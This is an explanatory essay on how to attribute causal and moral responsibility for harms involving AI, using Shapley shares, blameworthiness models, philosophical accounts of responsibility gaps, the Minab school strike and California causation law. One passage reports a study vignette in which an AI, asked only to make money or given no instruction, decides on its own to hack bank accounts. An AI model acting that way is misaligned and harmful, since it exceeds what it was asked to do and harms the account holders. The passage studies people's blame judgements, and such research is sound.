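The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group. S has s members, and v(S) is the harm it produces.

In the diet case, the injury requires the user's act and at least one platform. Three contributors can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival completes the injury |
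|---|---|
| User, platform A, platform B | Platform A |
| User, platform B, platform A | Platform B |
| Platform A, user, platform B | User |
| Platform B, user, platform A | User |
| Platform A, platform B, user | User |
| Platform B, platform A, user | User |

The user completes the injury in four of the six orders, so her share is 2/3. Each platform completes it in one, so each has a share of 1/6.

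The user's degree of responsibility is 1, because there would have been no injury without her act. Each platform's is 1/2, because its choice would have mattered only if the other platform had not shown the clip.

| | User | Platform A | Platform B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

### What the two sets of numbers mean

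The Shapley shares divide a single injury, so they add up to one. The user's share is four times each platform's because the injury required her but only one of the two platforms. This doesn't mean she behaved four times as badly. The calculation doesn't include age or knowledge, so the shares would be the same if she were 14 years old and the platforms knew the diet was dangerous. A jury that splits fault 70/30 between two companies also weighs their conduct, so its percentages are not Shapley values.

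The degrees of responsibility show that the user could have prevented the injury alone, while each platform could have done so only if the other had also acted. This helps in deciding whom to regulate, because a rule that bound only one platform would not have prevented the injury. The degrees are not shares of a total. Dividing them by their sum gives 50%, 25% and 25%, but these percentages no longer show how close each party was to being decisive, and no principle of fair division supports them.

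A share is also different from a probability. If there is a 20% chance that ranking was a but-for cause of an injury, it is uncertain whether ranking made any difference. Assigning a platform a 1/6 share assumes that everyone agrees on what happened.

We also have to test for causation before applying Shapley's formula. On the evening when the rival only had the clip waiting, the formula would give the rival 1/6 of the harm, even though it never showed the user the clip. This is because the rival and the user would have produced the injury without the first feed. If we first remove the rival because it was not a cause, the user and the first feed get half each.

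### Who counts as a party?

Suppose one company had owned both platforms that evening. The user and the company would each have been necessary for the harm, so each would have a Shapley share of 1/2. With separate platforms, the user's share was 2/3 and the platforms' combined share was 1/3. If ten independent platforms had all shown her the clip, her share would be 10/11 and each platform's would be 1/110. An industry with many interchangeable products would therefore have a small share of each injury, however many injuries there were.

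Splitting a company can also increase its share. If one firm stores the clip, another ranks it, and the injury requires both, then the user and the two firms each have a 1/3 share. The firms' combined share is 2/3, up from 1/2 when they were one company. The effect of a split depends on whether the parts can replace each other.

Adding a party changes the shares too. If we count the person who made the clip, and nobody else would have made it, the maker and the user get 5/12 each and the platforms 1/12 each. The user's share falls from 67% to 42%, although she did nothing different and her degree of responsibility is still 1.

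Degrees of responsibility can change when parties combine. Halpern considers an 11–0 vote in which one person controls eight votes and another controls three. The first person has a degree of 1, compared with 1/6 for each of 11 separate voters. The second has a degree of 1/2 if the first could have split his votes 4–4. If the first had to cast all eight the same way, the second person's votes could not have changed the outcome.

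Shares are still useful despite these results, but investigators need rules about who is on the list of contributors. Companies under common control should count as one party, so that nobody can change a share by reorganising on paper. An investigator should also recalculate the shares for every plausible list and report the range.

People's judgements also depend on which contributors are listed. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, including one about a weight-loss plan. The jurors could divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system itself, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to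 the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

If the AI is removed from the division of responsibility, the way its share is reassigned can affect the victim's compensation. Suppose a juror assigns 30% to the AI, 40% to the company that deployed it, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. Scaling up the other three shares in proportion moves part of the AI's share to the victim, even though the calculation looks neutral. Her share rises to about 14%, which could reduce her compensation. Giving the AI's whole share to the company leaves hers at 10%.

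People may also judge a human more harshly for working with a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found, across four studies with 1,801 participants, that people held a human more responsible for a mistake when the human's partner was an AI than when it was another human. This is evidence about how people assign blame, and it is a reason to check a caseworker's share of the responsibility against what she could have done.

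### Adding what a party could have known

Chockler and Halpern use the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen to distinguish responsibility from blame. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they consider possible before acting.

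Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also take into account what it would have cost to act differently:

blameworthiness = δ × (K − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ K

Here δ is how much the action raised the probability of the bad outcome compared with the alternative, or zero if it didn't raise it. K is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger K gives cost less weight. If the alternative costs no more than the action, δ is not discounted. One compares the action with every alternative and takes the highest result. Someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying gets little blame, because the cost of that alternative is so high.

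Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge blameworthiness using the probabilities a person should have believed, even if the person believed different ones. This covers a drunk driver who thinks he is safe and a doctor who never read the warning about a drug. It also means a company can't reduce its blameworthiness by refusing to study its own feed.

The answer still depends on how one describes the outcome. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 users are injured under engagement ranking and 400 when posts appear in date order. If the outcome is one user's injury, engagement ranking raises its probability by only δ = 0.001, and the company looks almost blameless. If the outcome is instead "at least 450 of our 100,000 users are injured", and the injuries are independent of one another, it is nearly certain under engagement ranking and very unlikely in date order, so δ is about 0.98. The company's choice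 is the same in both calculations, but the second description fits it better because the company chose a ranking for all its users at once.

The weight given to money matters almost as much. If date order would have cost the company $20 million, the 0.98 becomes 0.78 when K is $100 million and 0.20 when K is $25 million. The formula doesn't determine K, so someone has to decide how much a company's revenue should count against injuries.

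### When everyone expects the others to do it

A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten of the fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish and concludes that his own restraint would achieve nothing, so they all overfish. Each gets almost no blame under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. The same applies to two platforms that each expect the other to show a clip.

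Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, begin instead with the blame of the group. They ask how much less likely the outcome would have been if its members had coordinated, and reduce the result if coordinating would have been costly. If no two fishermen speak the same language, the group has little blame. They then divide the group's blame by the Shapley value, which is the only method that meets three conditions:

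- The shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Renaming the parties changes nothing.
- If a party adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in another, its share in the first situation is at least as large.

This approach helps with the two rival companies that each accepted 20 excess injuries, although together they could have prevented 400. Because the companies are alike, it assigns 200 injuries to each, which accounts for all 400. The result is the same however many injuries each could have prevented alone. A company could reply that agreeing with its rival would have been difficult, but that is a reason to reduce its blame, not the number of injuries assigned to it.

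In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. Based on the beliefs of one of these five, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and her share is 0.073. If switching her vote had been a quarter as burdensome for her, her share would be 0.120. Another member thought her colleagues less likely to vote yes, and based on her beliefs, her share is 0.125 and the group's total is 0.560. Shares add up to the group total only if they are all calculated from the same set of beliefs, so an investigator comparing a platform with a user should use one set for both rather than each party's own.

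### Decisions that follow one another

An official's reaction to a score depends on how good the score has been, and this can make the Shapley value punish good behaviour. In an invented case, a vendor supplies a poor risk model when it could have supplied a perfect one. If the caseworker relies on the poor model, ten families suffer a wrongful decision. If she ignores it, nine do. If she relied on the perfect model, none would. The Shapley value can divide the harm that each party, alone or with the other, could have prevented:

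| What the caseworker does | Wrongful decisions | Caseworker's share | Vendor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the poor model | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Ignores the poor model | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

She spares one family by ignoring the model, but her share of the harm rises from 0.5 to 4.5, because a better model would no longer have helped unless she also changed her behaviour.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proves that the Shapley value can have this fault. It also studies the Banzhaf index, which gives every group equal weight and can assign more blame than there is harm. For the user and the two platforms, the index gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, a total of 1.25. The paper's own method avoids both problems by leaving some of the blame unassigned. The paper also proposes that nobody should get more blame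 merely because the records of what people did are incomplete, which is a sensible rule when the platform holds the logs.

When parties can act more than once, the degree of responsibility can also favour repeat offenders. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who gets a degree of 1 if he would have poisoned a drink only once, but 1/2 if he would have done it at every opportunity, because more of his own acts would then have to change to prevent the death. By the same logic, a feed that would have recommended the clip again the next day gets a lower degree than one that would have stopped. The paper's revised measure does not count a party's own further misconduct in its favour, so the assassin gets 1 in both cases.

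*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) traces how a single decision has its effect. In a simulated case of sepsis, a clinician followed an AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment failed. Overriding the AI would have given an 82% chance of success. About 46% of the override's effect would have come through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and the rest through changes in the patient's condition. The method uses the Shapley value to divide the 46% between the clinician and the AI. A large score for the AI means that its later choices would have responded strongly to the override, which isn't evidence that it did anything wrong.

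Engineers now use similar tools to find faults in teams of AI agents. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns one step of an agent's work many times and measures how the results change, using a Shapley estimate for steps that interact. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure. Finding that error is a good way to choose what to repair, but it assigns no share of the harm to a later reviewer who should have caught it. An investigator also can't rerun a caseworker's work many times, so she needs randomised trials or comparisons with similar cases for the human steps.

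### Avoidable and inevitable errors

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) assign errors to parties without calculating shares. In the arrangement they study, an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They compare each error with what would have happened if a person had decided everything. An error is *avoidable* if the person would have got the case right and *inevitable* if the person would have made the same mistake.

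They tested the scheme on chest X-rays, with a weak image model as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor:

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, and the AI did not flag it | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, and the AI flagged it | 2 | The human who decided |

The AI and the designer are therefore responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, even though asking for help would have prevented only 73. Qi and colleagues admit that this may seem odd for the other 83, but they argue that a responsible AI should always consider whether a person could help, whatever the result would have been. That is defensible as a standard of conduct. However, if a hospital used the 156 to estimate how many errors better flagging would prevent, its estimate would be 83 too high.

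The scheme also assumes that a person reviewing a flagged case decides as they would alone. Real reviewers often see the AI's output, and a wrong suggestion can mislead them. The experiment could not show this because the weaker model didn't influence the model playing the doctor. The table has no row for avoidable errors that doctors make on flagged cases because of the AI's suggestion.

In Qi and colleagues' other test, GPT-4, a model from 2023, replaced one of two human assessors who graded school essays. The combined grades had an agreement score of 0.478 with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Qi and colleagues subtract this score from 1 and report a blameworthiness of 0.522. That figure applies to the whole arrangement and doesn't divide the blame between GPT-4 and the remaining assessor. It also doesn't mean that 52% of the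 essays got the wrong grade, because the agreement score depends partly on how large the differences were.

### Does a useful contributor get too much blame?

Qi and colleagues object that the Shapley value tends to blame whoever contributes most to a task. Suppose an AI reads 900 scans that show tumours and misses nine, while a doctor reads 100 equally difficult ones and misses five. If we assign blame by the number of misses, the AI gets 64% of it, although its error rate is a fifth of the doctor's. If the doctor had read all 1,000 scans with their usual 5% error rate, they would have missed about 50.

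The objection is right about this calculation, but the fault is that the total being divided includes misses that would have happened under any realistic arrangement. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide only the avoidable part of a risk. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they crash. Had both braked, the first would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance, leaving a 12% risk of a crash. Braking would therefore have reduced the risk by 88 percentage points, and they assign 64 of those to the first car and 24 to the second.

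The first car gets a larger share because its better brakes could have done more to prevent the crash. That seems fair if the second car's worse brakes were bad luck. But if the second car had no working brakes, the same formula would give it no share. A platform that never built a way to remove dangerous clips could escape responsibility in the same way. To prevent this, the analysis has to include the earlier decision to drive without brakes, or to launch without moderation.

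### When not to ask for a share

The philosopher David Cooper compared some group wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of its ingredients, so no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. Friedenberg and Halpern note that he would probably reject their requirement that individual shares add up to the group's blame. The example of the user and a single platform gives his view some support. Each was necessary, and the Shapley value gives them half each only because it treats them alike. No measurement of the clip or the diet could confirm or refute that split.

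Many decisions don't require dividing the harm into shares. A regulator choosing between two changes to a feed should compare how many injuries each would prevent. The same injury may count in both totals, because either change alone could prevent it. An engineer needs to know which step to repair. Shares are useful when several parties have to split a fixed cost, such as a bill for treatment, and have agreed on who the parties are and what each did.

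Even then the evidence may be missing. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies training data, another trains a model, a third adapts it, a fourth deploys it and a user does harm with it. It would be difficult to prove each one's share of responsibility. The paper suggests compensation funds as a complement to fault-based claims. In the United States, a tax on each dose of vaccine pays for injuries, and about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for feeds could pay the injured user without proof that a platform's share was one sixth. But it would give each platform little reason to change its ranking unless platforms with more dangerous feeds had to pay more into the fund.

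## Deciding who must answer when no one had full control

A compensation fund could pay the injured user without anyone explaining why two platforms showed her the diet clip, and she may want that explanation too. People are *answerable* for a harm if others can fairly demand that they explain what they did and, if the explanation is poor, apologise or put things right.

People can cause a harm without being answerable for it. Each of the 1,500 viewers who watched the clip to the end helped it to spread, but they couldn't have known where it would go next, so none of them owes the user an explanation. A chief executive who joined one of the platforms last week did nothing to cause the injury, but she has to answer for the company because that is part of her job. Someone who is answerable may still not be to blame. For example, a police officer who accepted a low rating from VioGén might explain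 that she had read the file and found nothing in it to contradict the score.

When a harm results from many people's actions, each of them may have an explanation like the officer's. Philosophers disagree about whether nobody is responsible in such cases or whether we have only failed to identify who is.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the results. Thompson rejected two common solutions. One is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything. But a minister may have known nothing about the decision, and announcing that she takes full responsibility can become a ritual with no consequences. The other is to blame the organisation as a whole, which gives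 no individual a reason to act differently.

Thompson preferred to ask of each official separately whether her act or omission contributed to the result, and whether she acted out of ignorance or compulsion. He also examined the excuses that officials give, two of which are common in cases involving AI. An official may say that somebody else would have done the same thing, but she can be replaceable and still have contributed to the result. Or she may say that she merely gave advice. Thompson did not think that advisers escape responsibility just because someone else makes the decision, and a company that sells risk scores to the police is in much the same position.

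Thompson's approach works less well if everyone made a small, forgivable mistake. Suppose a clerk enters an old address, an analyst skips one check because she is busy, and a supervisor trusts them both. Someone may die as a result, although none of them deserves much blame. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he turned to the people who oversee an organisation's design. If small mistakes can combine to kill someone, somebody should have the job of finding that weakness, and that person can answer for failing to fix it.

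### Machines that nobody could predict

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a different problem:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that keeps learning after its release changes its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
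3. Neither of them therefore has enough control, so it is unfair to hold either responsible.

Matthias concluded that we must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. A feed that retrains itself every few minutes seems to fit his description.

The second step is weaker than it looks. A company can't predict which clip will reach which teenager, but it can predict that a feed ranked by watch time will show dieting videos to some people who linger on them. It also chose to release software whose behaviour it couldn't fully predict. A defender of Matthias could reply that this makes the company responsible for taking a risk, not for the particular injury, and that nobody is to blame for the injury if the risk was reasonable. That may be right, but the same is true of a careful surgeon whose patient dies, so the problem isn't specific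 to machines that learn.

Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denies that there is a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He draws on a distinction between three kinds of responsibility: whether an action reflects someone's character, whether they can give reasons for it, and whether it is appropriate to sanction them. One kind may apply even if another doesn't. For example, an engineer who meant no harm can still explain why she gave replies a large weight. Tigard also thinks that people can respond to the machine itself, for instance by correcting it. Correcting the machine helps prevent further injuries, but it gives someone who has already been injured nobody to question, so his argument is more convincing about the people around the machine than about the machine itself.

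### Blaming the nearest operator

When a person acts on an AI system's output, there is usually somebody to blame, but it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

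One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots reacted wrongly. But Elish points out that automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she bore some responsibility. Elish's argument allows that operators can be at fault. To show that someone is a crumple zone, an investigator has to compare the blame she received with what she could have done, given the time and information she had and the pressure she was under.

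### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, considers harms that result from many actions, none of which is wrong in itself. He proposes that everyone whose action contributed should, by default, bear full responsibility for the result, whether or not they intended it. Someone can be excused if there is a good reason.

Floridi borrows three ideas. Strict liability, from law, holds people responsible even when they are not at fault. Back-propagation, from neural network training, sends an error backwards through a network so that each part can adjust. Common knowledge, from logic, means that everybody knows the rule and knows that the others know it. People who know beforehand that they will all answer for the result have a reason to check one another.

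One objection is that this treats the viewer who watched the diet clip to the end the same as the company that designed the ranking. Floridi can reply that he wants to improve the network rather than punish people, and that responsibility in his sense doesn't imply guilt. But telling millions of viewers that they are fully responsible would achieve little, because they can't see or change what their viewing does. The proposal is more attractive for a small group of organisations that can all change the system, such as a score's developer, the agency that buys it and the court that relies on it.

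### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long demanded "meaningful human control", often without defining it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
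- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do and understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

VioGén would fail the first condition if a woman's report of a new death threat changed neither her rating nor what the police did. It would fail the second if the officers didn't know how often low ratings were wrong, and the engineers who did know were unaware of how much the police relied on the ratings. Both conditions could fail even if an officer approved every rating by hand, while a car's automatic brake could meet both without anyone touching it.

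The two conditions leave open whose reasons should count. A feed ranked by engagement responds very well to its owner's wish to keep people watching, but much less well to a viewer's wish to recover from an eating disorder. The conditions also don't determine who should answer when control is missing. The natural candidate is whoever put the system to use without that control, so the account is most useful before a harm occurs, when that person can still decide not to use the system.

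### Five questions for a case

Each of these positions directs attention to different people. An investigator can combine them by asking the same five questions about everyone involved:

| Question | Why it matters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Other people were working towards an aim that this person chose | Performance targets, ranking weights, contracts |
| Who could foresee the harm? | People can't guard against something they had no reason to expect | Test results, complaints, published research |
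| Who could have changed the outcome cheaply? | It is hard to excuse someone for omitting an easy precaution | The cost of each change and who had authority to make it |
| Who profited? | People who gain from a risk can fairly be asked to bear some of its cost | Revenue, savings, time gained |
| Who knew of earlier harm? | Ignorance is a poor excuse after the first case | Incident reports and the dates on which people received them |

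The test of foresight should be whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the particular victim. Otherwise, Matthias's responsibility gap will reappear everywhere. The answers should also record when each party learned what it knew, because something a company learned in May can't count against a decision it made in March. Profit is the weakest ground for blame, since a company can profit from a product without having had any way to prevent an injury.

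In the diet case, the user chose to lose weight and could have closed the app at no financial cost, though closing it may be very hard for someone who is already ill. The company chose to rank by engagement and earned money from it. If its own researchers had told it about earlier injuries, it would have far more to answer for than she does, even though the injury could not have happened without her act and her numerical share of it might be larger.

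### How people judge humans and AI

Ordinary judgements about responsibility don't follow any one of these theories. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US about an invented case in which an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several measures, including how far each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame. One experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided:

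| What the AI decided | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means (low agency) | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The means only (medium agency) | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the means (high agency) | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

In the medium version, the user asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and it chose to hack the bank. In the high version, he gave it no instruction and only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign. People gave the user a causal rating of 48 in the high version, about the same as when he asked for money.

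These ratings reflect more than whether the harm depended on someone. In the low-agency version, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user's contribution as without the AI's. Yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as having little autonomy and gave more weight to the person directing it. An investigator therefore shouldn't treat popular opinion about who or what caused a harm as evidence of what would have happened without that person or system.

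In the next experiment, the human and the AI swapped roles. People rated the human as more of a cause for every act:

| Act | Causal rating if a human did it | Causal rating if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 82 | 56 |
| Hacked the bank on instructions | 84 | 62 |
| Told the other only to make money | 51 | 27 |
| Chose to hack the bank and did it | 93 | 80 |

The swapped version is the closest to a harm that passes through an intermediary, because the AI proposes something and a person does it. In this version, participants held the person mainly responsible, as Elish would expect. But that person knowingly robs a bank, whereas an officer who accepts a wrong risk score doesn't know it is wrong, so people might judge her less harshly.

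Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer released the AI even though its tests had shown that the AI could attack banks. In the other, it had skipped the tests. People judged the developer similarly in both versions. They rated it about as much of a cause as the malicious user in the first version, and about as much as the AI in the second. Mentioning the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, especially when he had asked only for money. Describing the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, lowered the causal rating of the user who had asked only for money from 51 to 25.

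The user behaved no better in these versions. A company's lawyers could exploit this by describing its product as a long chain of components and suppliers. An investigator can guard against it by judging each person's conduct before comparing it with anyone else's.

People's judgements of responsibility also depend on how easily someone could have been replaced. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, described a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Suppose there are three spare carpenters but only one spare tailor, and each has a 50% chance of being free. Without the tailor who helped, the chance of having no ship would have been 50%. Without the carpenter who helped, it would have been only 12.5%, because all three spares would have had to be busy. Wu and Gerstenberg's model therefore assigns the tailor more responsibility, although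 both did equally necessary work.

Participants' judgments in three experiments largely matched the model's predictions. They held people more responsible when there were fewer possible replacements or when the replacements were less likely to be available. The model also worked for physical objects, so the effect doesn't depend on judging a person's character.

These experiments tested only good outcomes, so they are weak evidence about blame for harm. If the same pattern holds, people will put less blame on a platform with many similar rivals and on a clerk whom any colleague could replace. This is plausible as a description of how people think, but as a rule for deciding who must answer, it would excuse every company in an industry where all of them behave equally badly. Wu and Gerstenberg cite an experiment in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded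 in a market than when they decided alone. They may have been more willing because they thought someone else would do it anyway, which is a good reason not to accept that thought as an excuse.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, has named at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a preliminary military inquiry found the United States at fault. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base, but a wall had separated the two for about ten years.

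The US campaign relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System software. Maven combined radar, satellite images and communications into one picture of the battlefield and suggested which unit and weapons to use, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that in public demonstrations, a user can select a target the AI has detected, compare ways of attacking it and order the strike.

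Accounts differ on whether any of this contributed to the deaths. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who blame the people who compile target lists. The base had probably been on a list the US had built over decades, and analysts missed the changes in satellite images. Later reports give AI a larger role. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Pentagon investigators found that old intelligence, old images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't check either account against them.

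| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Missiles killed at least 157 people | Established: researchers have identified them by name |
| The United States fired the missiles | Strong evidence, including the preliminary inquiry, but no formal admission |
| The target data were out of date | Many consistent reports, based largely on unpublished findings |
| People ignored warnings to check the data | Reported by anonymous sources |
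| The US used Maven in the campaign | Established: a senior Pentagon official described its use |
| Maven proposed the school as a target | Not established |
| The school would have escaped without Maven | Not established |

Maven could have contributed in several ways. It could have proposed the school as a target, but this is hard to reconcile with a list that was decades old. It could have presented the old entry in a way that made it look reliable. Or it could have helped the military attack so many places at once that nobody had time to check them properly. More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. If speed was the problem, the right comparison is with a slower campaign, and the software could have contributed without making any error.

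It may be impossible to find out whether AI was used at all. When journalists asked about another deadly strike, the US military replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI, as Airwars reports in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). A military that can't tell whether it used AI in a strike will struggle to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. The Pentagon should answer for the missing records, because it decides what its forces record.

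The five questions can still be partly answered. US political and military leaders set the goal, including the pace of the attack. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. Palantir supplied software that made this pace easier to achieve, but there is no evidence that the company chose it.

The Pentagon could also foresee this kind of harm. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research that attributed half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes an analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site years before the strike and wrote a note that others missed. Matthias's gap hardly arises here, because old data can lead to a strike on a school even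 when no machine has learned anything unexpected.

Several people could probably have prevented the strike with little effort. Albergotti explains that reviewers normally check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack and can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone did so for the school, which also had a public presence online. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that the military's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". If that is right, a safer design might have blocked the strike until someone had dealt with the warnings, and whoever decided against such a block, or never considered one, should explain why.

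Palantir profits from its military contracts, and Crootof notes that the government protects contractors from the cost of product liability. That doesn't show that Palantir did anything wrong, but a company protected from that cost has less reason to look for defects. It is therefore reasonable to expect Palantir to disclose, at least to investigators, what its software displayed about the school.

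The Pentagon knew of earlier harm. US strikes killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and 10 civilians there in 2021. In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce such mistakes and then hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof reports that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth it abandoned these policies and eliminated the posts. Those staff were hired to prevent errors like the one in Minab, though nobody has shown that they would have caught it. The evidence on AI is less clear. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm, but it appeared nearly nine months after the Minab strike, so it doesn't show what Palantir or the Pentagon knew beforehand.

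Blaming the AI protects the people who designed the process, including the commanders who set the pace. Blaming "human error" protects them too, and can turn a few analysts into a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over. Yet an official cited by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. On the present evidence, the Pentagon's leaders have the most to answer for, whether or not Maven contributed, because they controlled the pace, the checks and the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. How much Palantir must answer for depends on whether Maven displayed the school as a valid target and whether the person who approved the strike could see the warnings. Palantir and the Pentagon could disclose both facts.

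## Meeting the tests that courts and regulators apply

Someone harmed when people acted on an AI system's output can use the courts to obtain a company's records and make it pay. To win compensation, she usually has to prove that the company acted wrongfully, that she suffered a kind of harm the law covers, and that the wrongful act caused it. How strong the causal link must be depends on the country and the type of claim. Some regulators can act without proving that anyone in particular was harmed.

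### The substantial factor test

Judges in California explain the law to civil juries with standard instructions from the state's Judicial Council. One of these, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a *substantial factor* as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause.

The threshold for "substantial" is low. The Council cites rulings that a very minor force counts if it actually causes harm, but an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" one does not. A company therefore can't escape liability merely by proving that others contributed more. The contribution of each of the 1,500 people whose viewing helped spread the diet clip would probably fall below the threshold.

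The claimant has the usual civil burden of proof, so the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The Council uses "conduct" to mean the culpable act or omission behind the claim, which narrows the comparison. If a user claims that it was negligent for an app to send her notifications all night, jurors have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the same app had not sent those notifications, not with what would have happened if she had no app.

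### When judges leave out the but-for sentence

Instruction 430 ends with an optional sentence that states the but-for test, and leaving it out can be a mistake. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles, and General Motors had evidence that the crash would have broken them anyway. California's Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to an instruction on that point.

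The Council directs judges to omit the sentence when several causes operate independently at the same time and each would have been enough alone. The two feeds that showed a user the diet clip on the same evening fit this description. If the judge included the sentence, each company could win by arguing that the other's feed would have caused the same harm. Omitting it lets jurors find that both feeds were substantial factors, the same result the NESS test gives.

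California courts have extended the exception to harms with more than two causes, where some combinations of those causes are enough to produce the harm. Suppose three feeds show her the clip and seeing it twice is enough to persuade her. No single feed was necessary, but jurors could still hold all three companies liable.

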